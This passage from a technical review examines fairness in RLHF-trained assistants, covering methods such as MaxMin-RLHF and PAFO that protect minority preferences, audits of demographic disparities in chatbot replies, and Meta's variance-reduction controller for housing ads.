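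The paper also gives an upper limit of √(2 · KL) on how much training can increase the starting model's disparity, where KL measures how far training has moved the chatbot from that model. The limit is informative only when KL is small. A KL of 0.02 allows an increase of 20 percentage points, and a KL of 0.5 allows 100 points, the largest increase possible.

### How averaging drowns a minority

FARO protects demographic groups, so it needs demographic labels for the raters. Other experiments group people by what they want from an assistant. The main problem in those experiments is that a single reward model averages conflicting preferences.

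Suppose 80% of raters belong to a majority that chooses a short reply over a long one 90% of the time. The other 20% choose the short reply only 20% of the time. In the pooled data, the short reply wins

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of comparisons.

If the short reply wins 76% of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it ln(0.76 / 0.24) = 1.15 points higher than the long one. Training then amplifies the difference. If the starting model gives both replies equally often and the KL penalty weight β is 0.25, the odds of a short reply become e^(1.15/0.25), or about 100 to 1. The minority would choose the long reply 80% of the time but gets it about 1% of the time.

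Even if the minority were as large as the majority, the short reply would still win 55% of comparisons, because the majority's preference is stronger, and the chatbot would give the short reply 69% of the time. The long reply would win most comparisons only if more than 57% of raters wanted it.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, in their model, the error in a group's reward is at least proportional to the share of raters outside the group multiplied by a measure of how distinctive the group's preferences are.

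### Training for the worst-served group

MaxMin-RLHF (2024) trains a chatbot on the max-min objective described earlier. It first sorts the raters into groups. The program assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, refits each reward model to the raters in its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In the tests, all raters were in the right group after four rounds. Before each update during chatbot training, the program finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the policy for that group.

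Chakraborty and colleagues trained the language model Tulu2-7B in this way, again with simulated users from two groups with opposed preferences. GPT-4 judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's replies to the original's. The table shows these win rates for three pairs of groups. The second rate in each pair is for the group that became the minority.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
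|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

With a ten-to-one imbalance, ordinary training left the smaller group's win rate below 50%, so its members would have been better off with the original model. MaxMin brought both groups above 50% every time. However, the MaxMin models appear to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the middle column, where the second group's advantage is only 2 to 8 points. The evaluation used 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points.

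*SharedRep-RLHF* tested MaxMin with unbalanced data and found that it served the minority worse as the minority's share of the data shrank. MaxMin fits the minority's reward model only to the minority's comparisons, and a reward model fitted to very little data gives the policy a poor target. In a film-review task, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its scores approached the majority's.

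The paper's alternative keeps the max-min objective but changes the reward models. All groups share one layer, trained on everyone's comparisons to capture what people in general respond to, and each group has its own small set of weights on top. The paper derives an error bound for every group that shrinks as the total amount of data grows. This bound can't be right in general, since a group's own weights can be learned only from that group's choices, but sharing a layer can still help when groups have something in common.

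The experiments trained chatbots with both methods and scored their replies by the simulated preferences of each group. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted short, positive ones. In the maths task, everyone wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief ones and the minority preferred step-by-step questioning. The table gives the minority's average score.

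| Minority's share of data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: shared layer | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. The shared layer helped the minority most when data were scarce, but in maths it did worse than MaxMin once the minority supplied 15% of the data. MaxMin's maths score was lower when the minority supplied 5% of the data than when it supplied 1%, which suggests that chance differences between training runs had a large effect.

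On reviews with a 1% minority, the majority's score also rose, from 0.445 under MaxMin to 0.693. In the dialogue task mentioned earlier, the majority had the lower scores. With a 1% minority there, the shared layer raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. A max-min objective should raise the lowest score, so by that standard the method did worse than MaxMin on this task.

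### Separate reward models

A simpler response to averaging is to give each group its own reward model. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical replies. They sorted the raters into three clusters by the replies each had chosen and trained a reward model for each cluster.

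Compared with a single reward model, this raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points, without lowering any group's accuracy. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 68.8% and from 40.3% to 73.1% for the two groups that the paper calls minorities. It rose from 56.2% to 63.5% for the "majority", which ended up with the lowest accuracy of the three.

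The experiment is weak evidence about minorities, though. The simulation put 20 raters in each group, so the majority group was no larger than the others. The single reward model did worse than a coin toss, so it was an easy baseline to beat. The test set also had only about 240 comparisons. If these were spread evenly across the groups, the difference between two groups' accuracies has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the change in the gap could be due to chance.

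Separate reward models also require the operator to know which group a new user belongs to. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, try to get their benefits in a single model. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a personalised reward model on everyone's data. Its inputs include a learned numerical description of the user and some of the user's past choices.
2. Copy this model and train the copy further on the minority's data alone, which produces a minority specialist.
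3. Start a new model from the specialist and train it on everyone's data again. It learns from the users' actual choices and also imitates a teacher, which is the specialist for minority users and the first model for everyone else.

PAFO's final model needs no group labels in use, because it has learned to work from the user's description and history. In one example, a user who likes literary replies asks for three things needed for a successful job hunt and prefers an answer in rhyming verse. The first model gave that preference a probability of about 2%, and the final model gave it about 66%.

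Zhao and colleagues tested PAFO on two datasets with simulated users. In Personal-LLM, each of 100 users gave different weights to the scores of ten existing reward models, and the minority was the 15% of users whose choices agreed least with the others'. In DSP, each of 500 users preferred one of five styles, such as academic or literary, and the minority was the users who preferred the three rarest styles, with 5% of users for each. The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly.

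| Reward model | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| Personalised | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Personalised, minority reweighted | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |

Compared with an ordinary reward model, PAFO raised accuracy for the minority by 18 points on Personal-LLM and 43 points on DSP. Accuracy for the majority rose by 3 points on Personal-LLM and fell very slightly on DSP. But personalisation alone accounts for about three quarters of the minority's gain on Personal-LLM and nearly nine tenths of it on DSP.

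Reweighting, which only multiplies the weight of each minority comparison by 1.1 to 1.3, came close to PAFO. PAFO's lead of 1.67 points on the Personal-LLM minority test set amounts to five pairs out of 300 (15 users with 20 pairs each). On DSP, reweighting lowered the majority's score by 2 points compared with the personalised model, which fits Zhao and colleagues' argument that existing fairness methods help one group at the other's expense, but on Personal-LLM it helped both groups.

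Personalisation doesn't always help the minority. Two other personalised methods scored 50.33% and 34.00% for the minority on Personal-LLM, both below the ordinary reward model's score. A method that fits each user separately can still learn mostly from the preferences common in its training data.

The specialist's results show how much accuracy is lost by using a single model for all users. If an operator could identify minority users on Personal-LLM, it could use the specialist for them, with 86.67% accuracy, and the personalised model for everyone else, with 89.29%. PAFO achieves about 30% of the specialist's improvement over the personalised model on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP.

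### Constraints, alternatives and trained chatbots

FARO is the only one of these methods that sets a limit on disparity. The others change what the program maximises or how it learns, without setting a tolerance that an auditor could check. PAFO, for instance, is meant to help the minority without harming the majority, but its training objective does not rule out such harm.

| Source | How it treats disparity | Trained a chatbot? | Whose results it measured |
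|---|---|---|---|
| *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* | Constraint | No | People mentioned in prompts |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Max-min objective | Yes | Simulated users |
| *SharedRep-RLHF* | Max-min objective with a shared layer | Yes | Simulated users |
| Gopinadh and colleagues | Separate reward models | No | Simulated users |
| Zhao and colleagues | Specialists merged into one model | No | Simulated users |

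None of these studies trained a chatbot on a fairness-constrained reward model and then measured how well it served different groups of users. The two that trained chatbots used max-min objectives and simulated users. Song's experiment with Phi-1.5 examined how bias spreads but did not test whether a constraint stops it.

It is therefore uncertain how much a more accurate reward model would help the users concerned. Chakraborty and colleagues provide some evidence, because they reported both the accuracy of their single reward models and the win rates of the chatbots trained on them. These are the results for the smaller group in the first pair:

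| Ratio of the groups | Reward model's accuracy | Chatbot's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 70.4% | 52.0% |
| 2 to 1 | 48.8% | 44.0% |
| 6 to 1 | 45.2% | 48.0% |
| 10 to 1 | 42.0% | 45.1% |

When the reward model's accuracy fell by 22 points, the chatbot's win rate fell by 8 points, and further falls in accuracy had no consistent effect. With 50 prompts, these win rates are too imprecise to establish a pattern. But if win rate is this weakly related to accuracy, PAFO's lead of about 2 points over reweighting might make no noticeable difference to the chatbot's users.

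## Audits of assistants: what disparities users meet

A limit on disparity is useful only if someone can measure the disparity. Auditors usually send a chatbot several versions of a request that differ only in what they reveal about the user, then compare the replies. This tests a version of counterfactual fairness and requires no demographic labels for real users. None of the audits below describes a model trained under a stated limit on gaps between groups, so they measure the disparities that such a limit would have to reduce.

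### User names in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) was the first large audit based on real chat requests. It studied how ChatGPT's replies change with the user's first name. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats, for example through its Memory feature, which stores facts about users for later conversations.

The researchers collected 1.1 million English requests from ChatGPT Plus subscribers and sorted most of them into 66 tasks, such as debugging code or writing a cover letter. They then generated new replies to each request as if the user had a typically female or male name, or a name typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. They replayed only the first message of each conversation, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

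To protect privacy, the researchers removed personal details from the requests and had the language model GPT-4o compare the replies. Human raters saw only conversations from two public datasets.

The researchers gave GPT-4o a request and two replies without saying which reply went with which name. They asked it whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, which reply would go to the woman. When an earlier version of the instructions revealed the groups, GPT-4o labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when the researchers swapped the groups.

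Chatbot replies vary at random, so some pairs look stereotyped by chance. Suppose a chatbot suggests an education project half of the time and an engineering project half of the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman gets the education project and the man gets the engineering one, and in another quarter it is the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore calculate a net rate:

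harmful stereotype rate = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair).

In this example the rate is zero, as it should be.

On a random sample of requests, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for all six models. It was highest in open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the other models stayed below 1% in every task. For GPT-4o mini, rates were about twice as high when the user's name came from Memory as when it came from a profile the user wrote. The study found no significant differences between groups in the accuracy, clarity or general quality of replies.

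The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.86 for gender, but only at 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. OpenAI was also testing its own models on data that outsiders can't see, although it published the instructions needed to run similar tests on other requests.

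### Stereotyping before and after reinforcement learning

Eloundou and colleagues also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning. The earlier versions had already learned from examples of good answers. The researchers used a random sample of requests and 18 tasks, which they selected partly because the models showed bias on them. Gender stereotyping fell in every case. The line that best fits the rates after reinforcement learning against the rates before has a slope of 0.21, so the final models stereotyped at about a fifth of the earlier rate.

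The paper mentions no group constraint in this training, so the comparison suggests that disparities can shrink considerably without one. Reinforcement learning may not have been solely responsible, though. Eloundou and colleagues note that other measures, applied after the models had learned from examples, may have contributed, and some of those could have targeted bias directly.

One of the study's examples suggests how ordinary training might help. When asked what 44:4 is, GPT-4o mini before reinforcement learning gave "Melissa" an answer about the ratio of adults to infants and "Anthony" an answer about chromosomes. The final model gave both the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11. If a model reliably gives the right answer, the user's name is less likely to affect it. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because stereotyping also fell in story writing, where there is no single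 right answer.

The result is compatible with the earlier finding that training on pooled preferences can harm a minority, because a first name doesn't reveal which kind of reply a user prefers.

OpenAI now runs a harder version of the name test on new models. For its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5, it used more than 600 requests on which GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI divides them by ten to allow for the difficulty of the requests. GPT-5.5 scored 0.0112, compared with 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2 and 0.0088 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 on a par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the other two, so these releases show no clear improvement. The test may also miss new weaknesses, because OpenAI chose the requests based on an older model's biases.

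### Profiles in an assistant's memory

An assistant's memory can hold much more than a user's name. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models invented user profiles. Each of the 30 profiles had two versions, one with advantages such as wealth and useful connections and one with obstacles such as poverty.

The models then took a test of emotional understanding designed for people. One question asks what Kevin is most likely to feel when he unexpectedly learns he will be promoted (the correct answer is joy). Since the questions are about other people, the user's profile should not affect the answers. Fang and colleagues also removed nine of the 42 questions because human reviewers thought the answers might reasonably vary between demographic groups.

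Both kinds of profile changed accuracy significantly in 11 of the 15 models, usually for the worse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
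| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Six models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, and one, Qwen2.5 7B, was more accurate for disadvantaged users. In several models, however, adding any profile reduced accuracy by more than the gap between the two groups. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell by 20 points with advantaged profiles and 23 with disadvantaged ones. The model would satisfy a constraint that allowed a 5-point gap between the groups, even though it would be more accurate for both without a profile. Auditors need replies without a profile as a baseline to detect this kind of failure.

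Fang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning two small models on 500 pairs of replies, in which the preferred reply was correct and treated the user's profile as irrelevant. In one of the models, Gemma-2-2B, accuracy with profiles rose from 53.3% to 63.7%, and a 5.5-point gap favouring advantaged users became a 2.3-point gap favouring disadvantaged users. The model's instruction-following score fell from 59.5% to 55.4%. The method has no tolerance or multiplier, so nothing in the training stops the gap from reversing.

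### Refusals, tone and salary advice

The most basic check in an audit is whether the assistant helps everyone. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) sent 30 career questions to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Each question began with a stated identity, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", drawn from eight combinations of age, gender and origin. Neither model refused any request, so an audit that measured only refusals would have found no disparity.

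GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", in its replies to younger men than to older women born in the United States. This is weak evidence of unequal treatment, because the difference was at most about half a word in a 150-word reply. The researchers, who describe the study as exploratory, compared 28 pairs of identities on each measure without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two pairs per measure would look significant by chance. It is also unclear which group is better off, since cautious advice may be more honest or merely less useful.

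In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked four models what salary a job applicant in Denver should request. The prompts gave the field, the seniority level and the applicant's sex, ethnicity or migrant status, and the researchers ran each one 30 times. The suggested salaries differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons between identities, when chance alone would produce about 20. The models often advised women to ask for substantially less than men.

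The researchers then combined the identities with the highest average suggestions into one persona and those with the lowest into another. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the models suggested significantly more to a "male Asian expatriate" than to a "female Hispanic refugee". Because the researchers chose these identities for their extreme results, the comparison indicates how far the gaps can add up rather than their usual size.

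The same study found almost no disparity on a multiple-choice knowledge test, where accuracy differed significantly in only 5 of 720 comparisons. An auditor who used only that test would have cleared the models. However, the knowledge test assigned the identity to the model ("You are a female"), while the salary test assigned it to the user. The knowledge test therefore provides little evidence of how well the models answer questions from women.

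In another experiment, users gave an answer to a question and asked whether it was correct. Where results differed significantly by sex, the models were more likely to confirm a woman's answer, including when it was wrong. This favours women whose answers are right but misleads those whose answers are wrong. A single confirmation rate for right and wrong answers would hide this difference.

The direction of a gap can also depend on the model. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón et al., 2026) tested three models in Spanish with names that Chileans associate with high or low social status. Differences were small on average across nine subject areas and largest in advice about employment. In that advice, GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with high-status names, Qwen 2.5 wrote more positively to users with low-status names, and the newer Qwen 3.6 showed no significant difference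 in tone. An operator who corrected for one model's gap and kept the correction after switching models could make the new model's gap worse.

### Different cues for the same identity

An audit has to give the model a cue to the user's identity, and the choice of cue can reverse the result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts. They asked GPT-5.2 and two smaller models for advice on health, salaries and the law, using questions whose answers should not depend on race or gender. The cues were a first name, a stated identity, or an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the relevant group. For race, they also rewrote the questions in African American English.

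In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three subjects, at least two cues gave significant racial gaps in opposite directions, and the same was true of gender. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, for example, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. Tonneau and colleagues also counted how often a single cue contradicted the direction that most cues agreed on, and found that this happened in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures measure disagreement rather than error, because the majority of cues could be wrong.

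One reason for the disagreement is that models recognise some cues much more easily than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the race of users with Black cues, it answered "Black" with these frequencies:

| Cue | Share identified as Black |
|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.3% |
| First name | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names |
| Dialect | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | Below 2% |

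Cues also change the text in ways unrelated to identity. An earlier conversation makes the prompt longer, and dialect alters the grammar of the question. One of the smaller models, OLMo 2, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than that of the other models. Training a model to ignore the race it infers would not fix a gap like this, because the model responds to the wording.

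These results limit what the ChatGPT name study can establish, because low rates of stereotyping with names don't imply low rates with dialect or long conversation histories. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names cannot detect disparities caused by how people write or what they ask about, and cite research in which GPT-4 was less accurate for users with limited English or less education. Tonneau and colleagues recommend that auditors use several realistic cues and report results for each separately, since a pooled average could hide gaps in opposite directions.

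### Removing identity before the model answers

Instead of training a model under a constraint, an operator can keep irrelevant facts about the user away from it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, propose a method with three steps:

1. A program finds statements of identity in the request, and a language model decides whether each one is needed to answer it.
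2. The system deletes those that are not needed, and the assistant answers the remaining request.
3. If the operator wants personalisation, the assistant adapts the style of this answer to the user. The system then checks that the meaning is unchanged, and if it has changed, sends the neutral answer instead.

For example, if a user mentions being in high school and asks about a religious custom for Jewish men, the system deletes the reference to high school and keeps "Jewish".

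Zhang and colleagues tested the first two steps with 18 stated identities, three models and four sets of questions. They measured disparity as the average distance between each identity's score and the mean of all 18. The method reduced disparity by 77% on average. With Llama 3.3 on a test of common misconceptions, disparity fell from 0.89 to 0.15 percentage points. Accuracy was 80.5%, close to the 80.3% for questions that mentioned no identity, so the reduction did not come from giving groups worse answers. Instructing the models to ignore identity was less reliable, and it increased disparity on a test of harmful requests.

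This approach needs no tolerance or group labels. If two users' requests become identical after the second step, both have the same chance of receiving any given neutral answer. The weak point is deciding whether a stated identity is relevant to the question. In a manual check of 500 rewritten questions, people agreed with 98.8% of the system's decisions, but the system wrongly deleted "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. The system also acts only on identities that users state, so dialect and writing style still reach the model. Zhang and colleagues tested only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, not the large commercial assistants.

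### Wanted adaptation and unequal quality

A personalised assistant is supposed to treat users differently, so a fairness constraint has to separate the differences users want from those that leave some of them worse served. Abeliuk and colleagues warn that equalising replies could erase legitimate adaptation, and that current methods can't tell the two kinds of difference apart. For example, a user who mentions being vice-president of strategy at a consulting firm reveals both their status and their field of work. The field may properly affect the answer even if the status should not.

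In another example from the ChatGPT study, a user asks for restaurant recommendations and the model might suggest an Asian restaurant because the user has an Asian-sounding name. The same suggestion would be good personalisation for a user who had often asked about Korean food, because the assistant would be relying on something the user had said and not on a guess about the user's group.

The method of Zhang and colleagues suggests constraining the content of an answer but not its style. Facts, recommended amounts and safety warnings should be the same for everyone in the same situation, while length and vocabulary can follow the user's wishes. In their tests, the system could write at different reading levels for a high school student and someone with a PhD while keeping its answers almost equally accurate.

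The boundary between content and style is not always clear. Simplifying an explanation can remove a detail that the user needs, and a hesitant tone can discourage someone from acting on good advice. In the ChatGPT study, GPT-4o judged the reply to the female name to be the simpler one in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Its judgements of simplicity agreed only moderately with people's, so users might not notice the difference. Of those who did, some would find the simpler reply clearer and others would find it condescending. Limiting this gap makes sense only among users who have expressed the same preference, or none.

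Whether a model passes can also depend on the level at which an operator applies a limit. All six models in the ChatGPT study would have passed a 1% limit on stereotyping averaged over all requests, but if the limit had applied to each task separately, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have failed on story writing. If the limit applied to the average net rate, stereotypes in one task could even cancel reversed stereotypes in another, although reversed stereotypes were only about a tenth as common in that study. An operator who tries enough measures will probably find one that the model passes, which is one reason to choose the measures before running the test, as Abeliuk and colleagues advise.

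*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against prescribing specific fairness outcomes for general-purpose systems, because their developers can't foresee every use. It recommends disclosure and evaluation instead, so that people who know the context can act later. This is a good argument against applying a single constraint to everything a chatbot does, but it is weaker for tasks that an operator can identify in advance.

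Salary advice is one such task. An operator could require that

| average salary suggested to group A − average salary suggested to group B | ≤ $1,000

for users with the same job, experience and city. Auditors would test the limit separately with names, dialect, stated identities and conversation histories, and the assistant could still choose its tone and level of detail for each user. The operator would also have to compare the suggested figures with actual salaries, because an assistant that told everyone to ask for too little would meet the limit.

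## A deployed system tested twice: Meta's ad delivery

Meta has had to enforce a numerical limit on group disparities in a large live system. In January 2023, under a court settlement, it introduced a reinforcement learning controller that changes who sees housing ads on Facebook and Instagram in the United States. Meta tested the controller in simulation and on live traffic, and outside researchers later tested it by buying ads. An advertising system chooses content for each person, as a personalised assistant does, but it isn't an assistant because nobody asks it for anything.

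### The settlement and its measure

An advertiser on Meta's platforms chooses a target audience, but Meta's algorithms decide who in that audience sees the ad. Whenever Meta can show someone an ad, the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction, and Meta's predictions of what the person will click on affect the result. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that this process discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics in delivering housing ads.

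According to the Justice Department's case page, a court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. It also stopped using a tool for reaching people who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

"Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. It is the distance between two sets of shares. A group's actual share is its fraction of the ad's impressions, meaning the times the ad appeared on a screen. Its eligible share is its fraction of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that people in the target audience received over the previous 30 days. The formula is

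variance = ½ · Σ | eligible share of group g − actual share of group g |,

where the sum runs over women and men, or over four racial categories (Black, Hispanic, White and everyone else). Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give an example in which men and women each have an eligible share of 0.5, but men receive 0.4 of the impressions and women 0.6. The variance is ½ · (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men.

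This is close to demographic parity, because it compares how often groups receive an action and ignores whether they want or need it. Meta's engineers suggest it could also count as equal opportunity if being in the target audience makes a person "qualified" for the ad. But Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), a white paper on the system, leaves open whether groups with very different levels of interest should see an ad equally often, especially if that ad displaces others they would find more useful.

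The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at most 10% or 5%, so individual ads can exceed these limits. The table gives the final targets, which took effect at the end of 2023, and the results for May to August 2024 from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checks Meta's compliance.

| Variance | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
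|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A limit in percentage points is loose for a small group. Suppose a group has an eligible share of 10%, but the ad reaches none of its members and White users receive that group's share of impressions instead. The variance is ½ · (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so the ad still meets the 10% limit.

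### How the controller changes an auction

The controller works by changing an ad's score in the auction:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score.

An ad's total is its bid times a multiplier, plus a quality score, and the ad with the highest total wins. The bid reflects what the impression is worth to the advertiser, and the quality score reflects how the ad is likely to affect the user's experience. Without the controller, the multiplier is 1, so an ad with a bid of 5 and a quality score of 2 has a total of 7. If its strongest rival has a total of 12, a multiplier of 2 makes them equal.

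*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions of the system, one that can only raise bids and one that can also lower them. Each adjustment uses a fixed multiplier, chosen using past auctions. The higher multiplier would have brought a housing ad to the top about 40% of the time, and the lower multiplier would have sent it to the bottom about 85% of the time.

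The controller has two inputs. The first is a numerical summary of the user, which another model derives from data such as past clicks on ads. Meta leaves sex, race and features derived from them out of this summary. The second is the direction of the ad's variance, for example whether women have received less than their eligible share so far. The controller does not receive the size of the gap, so it treats an ad that is 1 point off the same as one that is 20 points off.

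The controller never receives a user's sex or race, so it can only work if the summary carries some information about them. Meta acknowledges that the summaries probably correlate with demographic characteristics. The controller learns which patterns of behaviour are more common in a group and raises bids for users who show them.

Once an ad starts running, the process has four steps:

1. The ad collects its first k impressions without any adjustment.
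2. The system counts those impressions by group, adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy, and calculates the variance.
3. The controller adjusts bids while the ad collects its next k impressions.
4. The system repeats the second and third steps until the campaign ends, then makes a final measurement.

The feedback is therefore late and noisy, and it covers a whole batch at once. The noise accumulates because the system adds new noise to every batch. If the noise in one batch has a standard deviation of 5 impressions, the total noise over 100 batches has a standard deviation of 50, whereas a single measurement at the end would have needed only 5.

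Ads with fewer impressions get fewer corrections. In Meta's example, with k = 15, an ad with 15,000 impressions goes through 1,000 batches, and one with 150 impressions goes through 10. A smaller k would allow more corrections but give users less privacy. Imana and colleagues note that Meta's public documents give neither the real k nor the strength of the privacy guarantee.

### A reward made only of fairness

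In each batch, the controller receives one point for every impression to an under-served group and loses one for every impression to an over-served group. If women are under-served and 9 of 15 impressions go to women, the reward is 9 − 6 = 3 before privacy noise is added.

The reward depends only on disparity, not on clicks, costs or the number of people who see the ad. Most of the methods described earlier maximise a return while limiting disparity, but this controller only reduces disparity, and the auction around it handles advertisers' interests. Meta does not use the 10% limit in training, but checks it afterwards when it measures finished campaigns. The system is a correction added to an existing policy rather than a policy trained under a constraint.

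The learning problem is also simpler than general reinforcement learning, because changing a bid does not affect which user comes next and the variance measurement stays the same until the batch ends. Timmaraju and colleagues therefore treat the task much like a contextual bandit, where the best policy is to take the best immediate action each time.

The remaining difficulty is that the reward covers a whole batch. A reward of 3 does not reveal which of the 15 impressions went to women. The program trains a neural network f that scores each impression separately and adjusts it so that the scores add up to the batch's reward, by minimising

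| f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(s_k) − R |,

where s₁ to s_k are the controller's inputs for each impression and R is the batch's reward. Over many batches, a user whose behaviour is more typical of women should get a higher score when women are under-served. The controller then raises the bid if the score is above zero. Meta trains it on simulated auctions, built from real logs, in which the program makes random adjustments. The trained policy stays fixed while it is in use.

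### When sex and race point in different directions

Meta trains one controller for sex and another for race, and each has an equal vote on every bid. If the two disagree, the bid is not adjusted, which Timmaraju and colleagues describe as the conservative choice. They also tried giving the attribute with the larger variance more weight, but equal votes worked better.

The version that can lower bids, however, lowers them where the other version would make no adjustment. Suppose an ad under-serves both women and Black people, and the controllers identify everyone's group correctly. Both controllers vote to raise the bid for Black women, only one does for Black men, only the other does for White women, and neither does for White men. Under the rules in the paper, the system would raise the bid for Black women and lower it for the other three groups, including Black men and White women, who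 each belong to an under-served category.

### Inferring race from a surname and a postcode

Most users tell Meta their sex, but Meta has no records of their race. It estimates race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census data on surnames and on where people live.

Consider an invented example with two groups. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and that 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans live in a certain postcode. Multiplying the surname and postcode figures gives weights of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White. The estimated probability that a person with this surname and postcode is Black is therefore 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%.

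Meta assigns a person to the most likely group if that group's probability is at least 50%, so it would count this person as Black. If the estimate is accurate, the label is wrong for one in three such people. A higher threshold would make the labels more reliable but leave more people unlabelled. Guidehouse tested a 60% threshold on artificial data. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, the share within the 10% limit rose from 78.6% to 80.5%, and the share within the 5% limit fell from 54.1% to 52.2%. Privacy noise, which was present only in Meta's calculation, may explain some of these differences.

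Shifts of two percentage points matter because Meta has met some targets narrowly. In Guidehouse's report for January to April 2024, 81.4% of ads were within the 10% limit for race, against a target of 80.1%. Errors in inferred race are a more basic problem, because they can hide part of a real gap and a reviewer who uses the same inferred labels cannot detect this.

### Meta's own tests

Timmaraju and colleagues measured how much the system reduced the share of housing ads with variance above 10%, counting only ads with at least 300 impressions. They compared ads with and without the system, first in the simulator and then in a two-week test on live traffic.

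| Version | Simulation: sex | Simulation: race | Live: sex | Live: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 51% | 54% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 68% | 76% | 54% |

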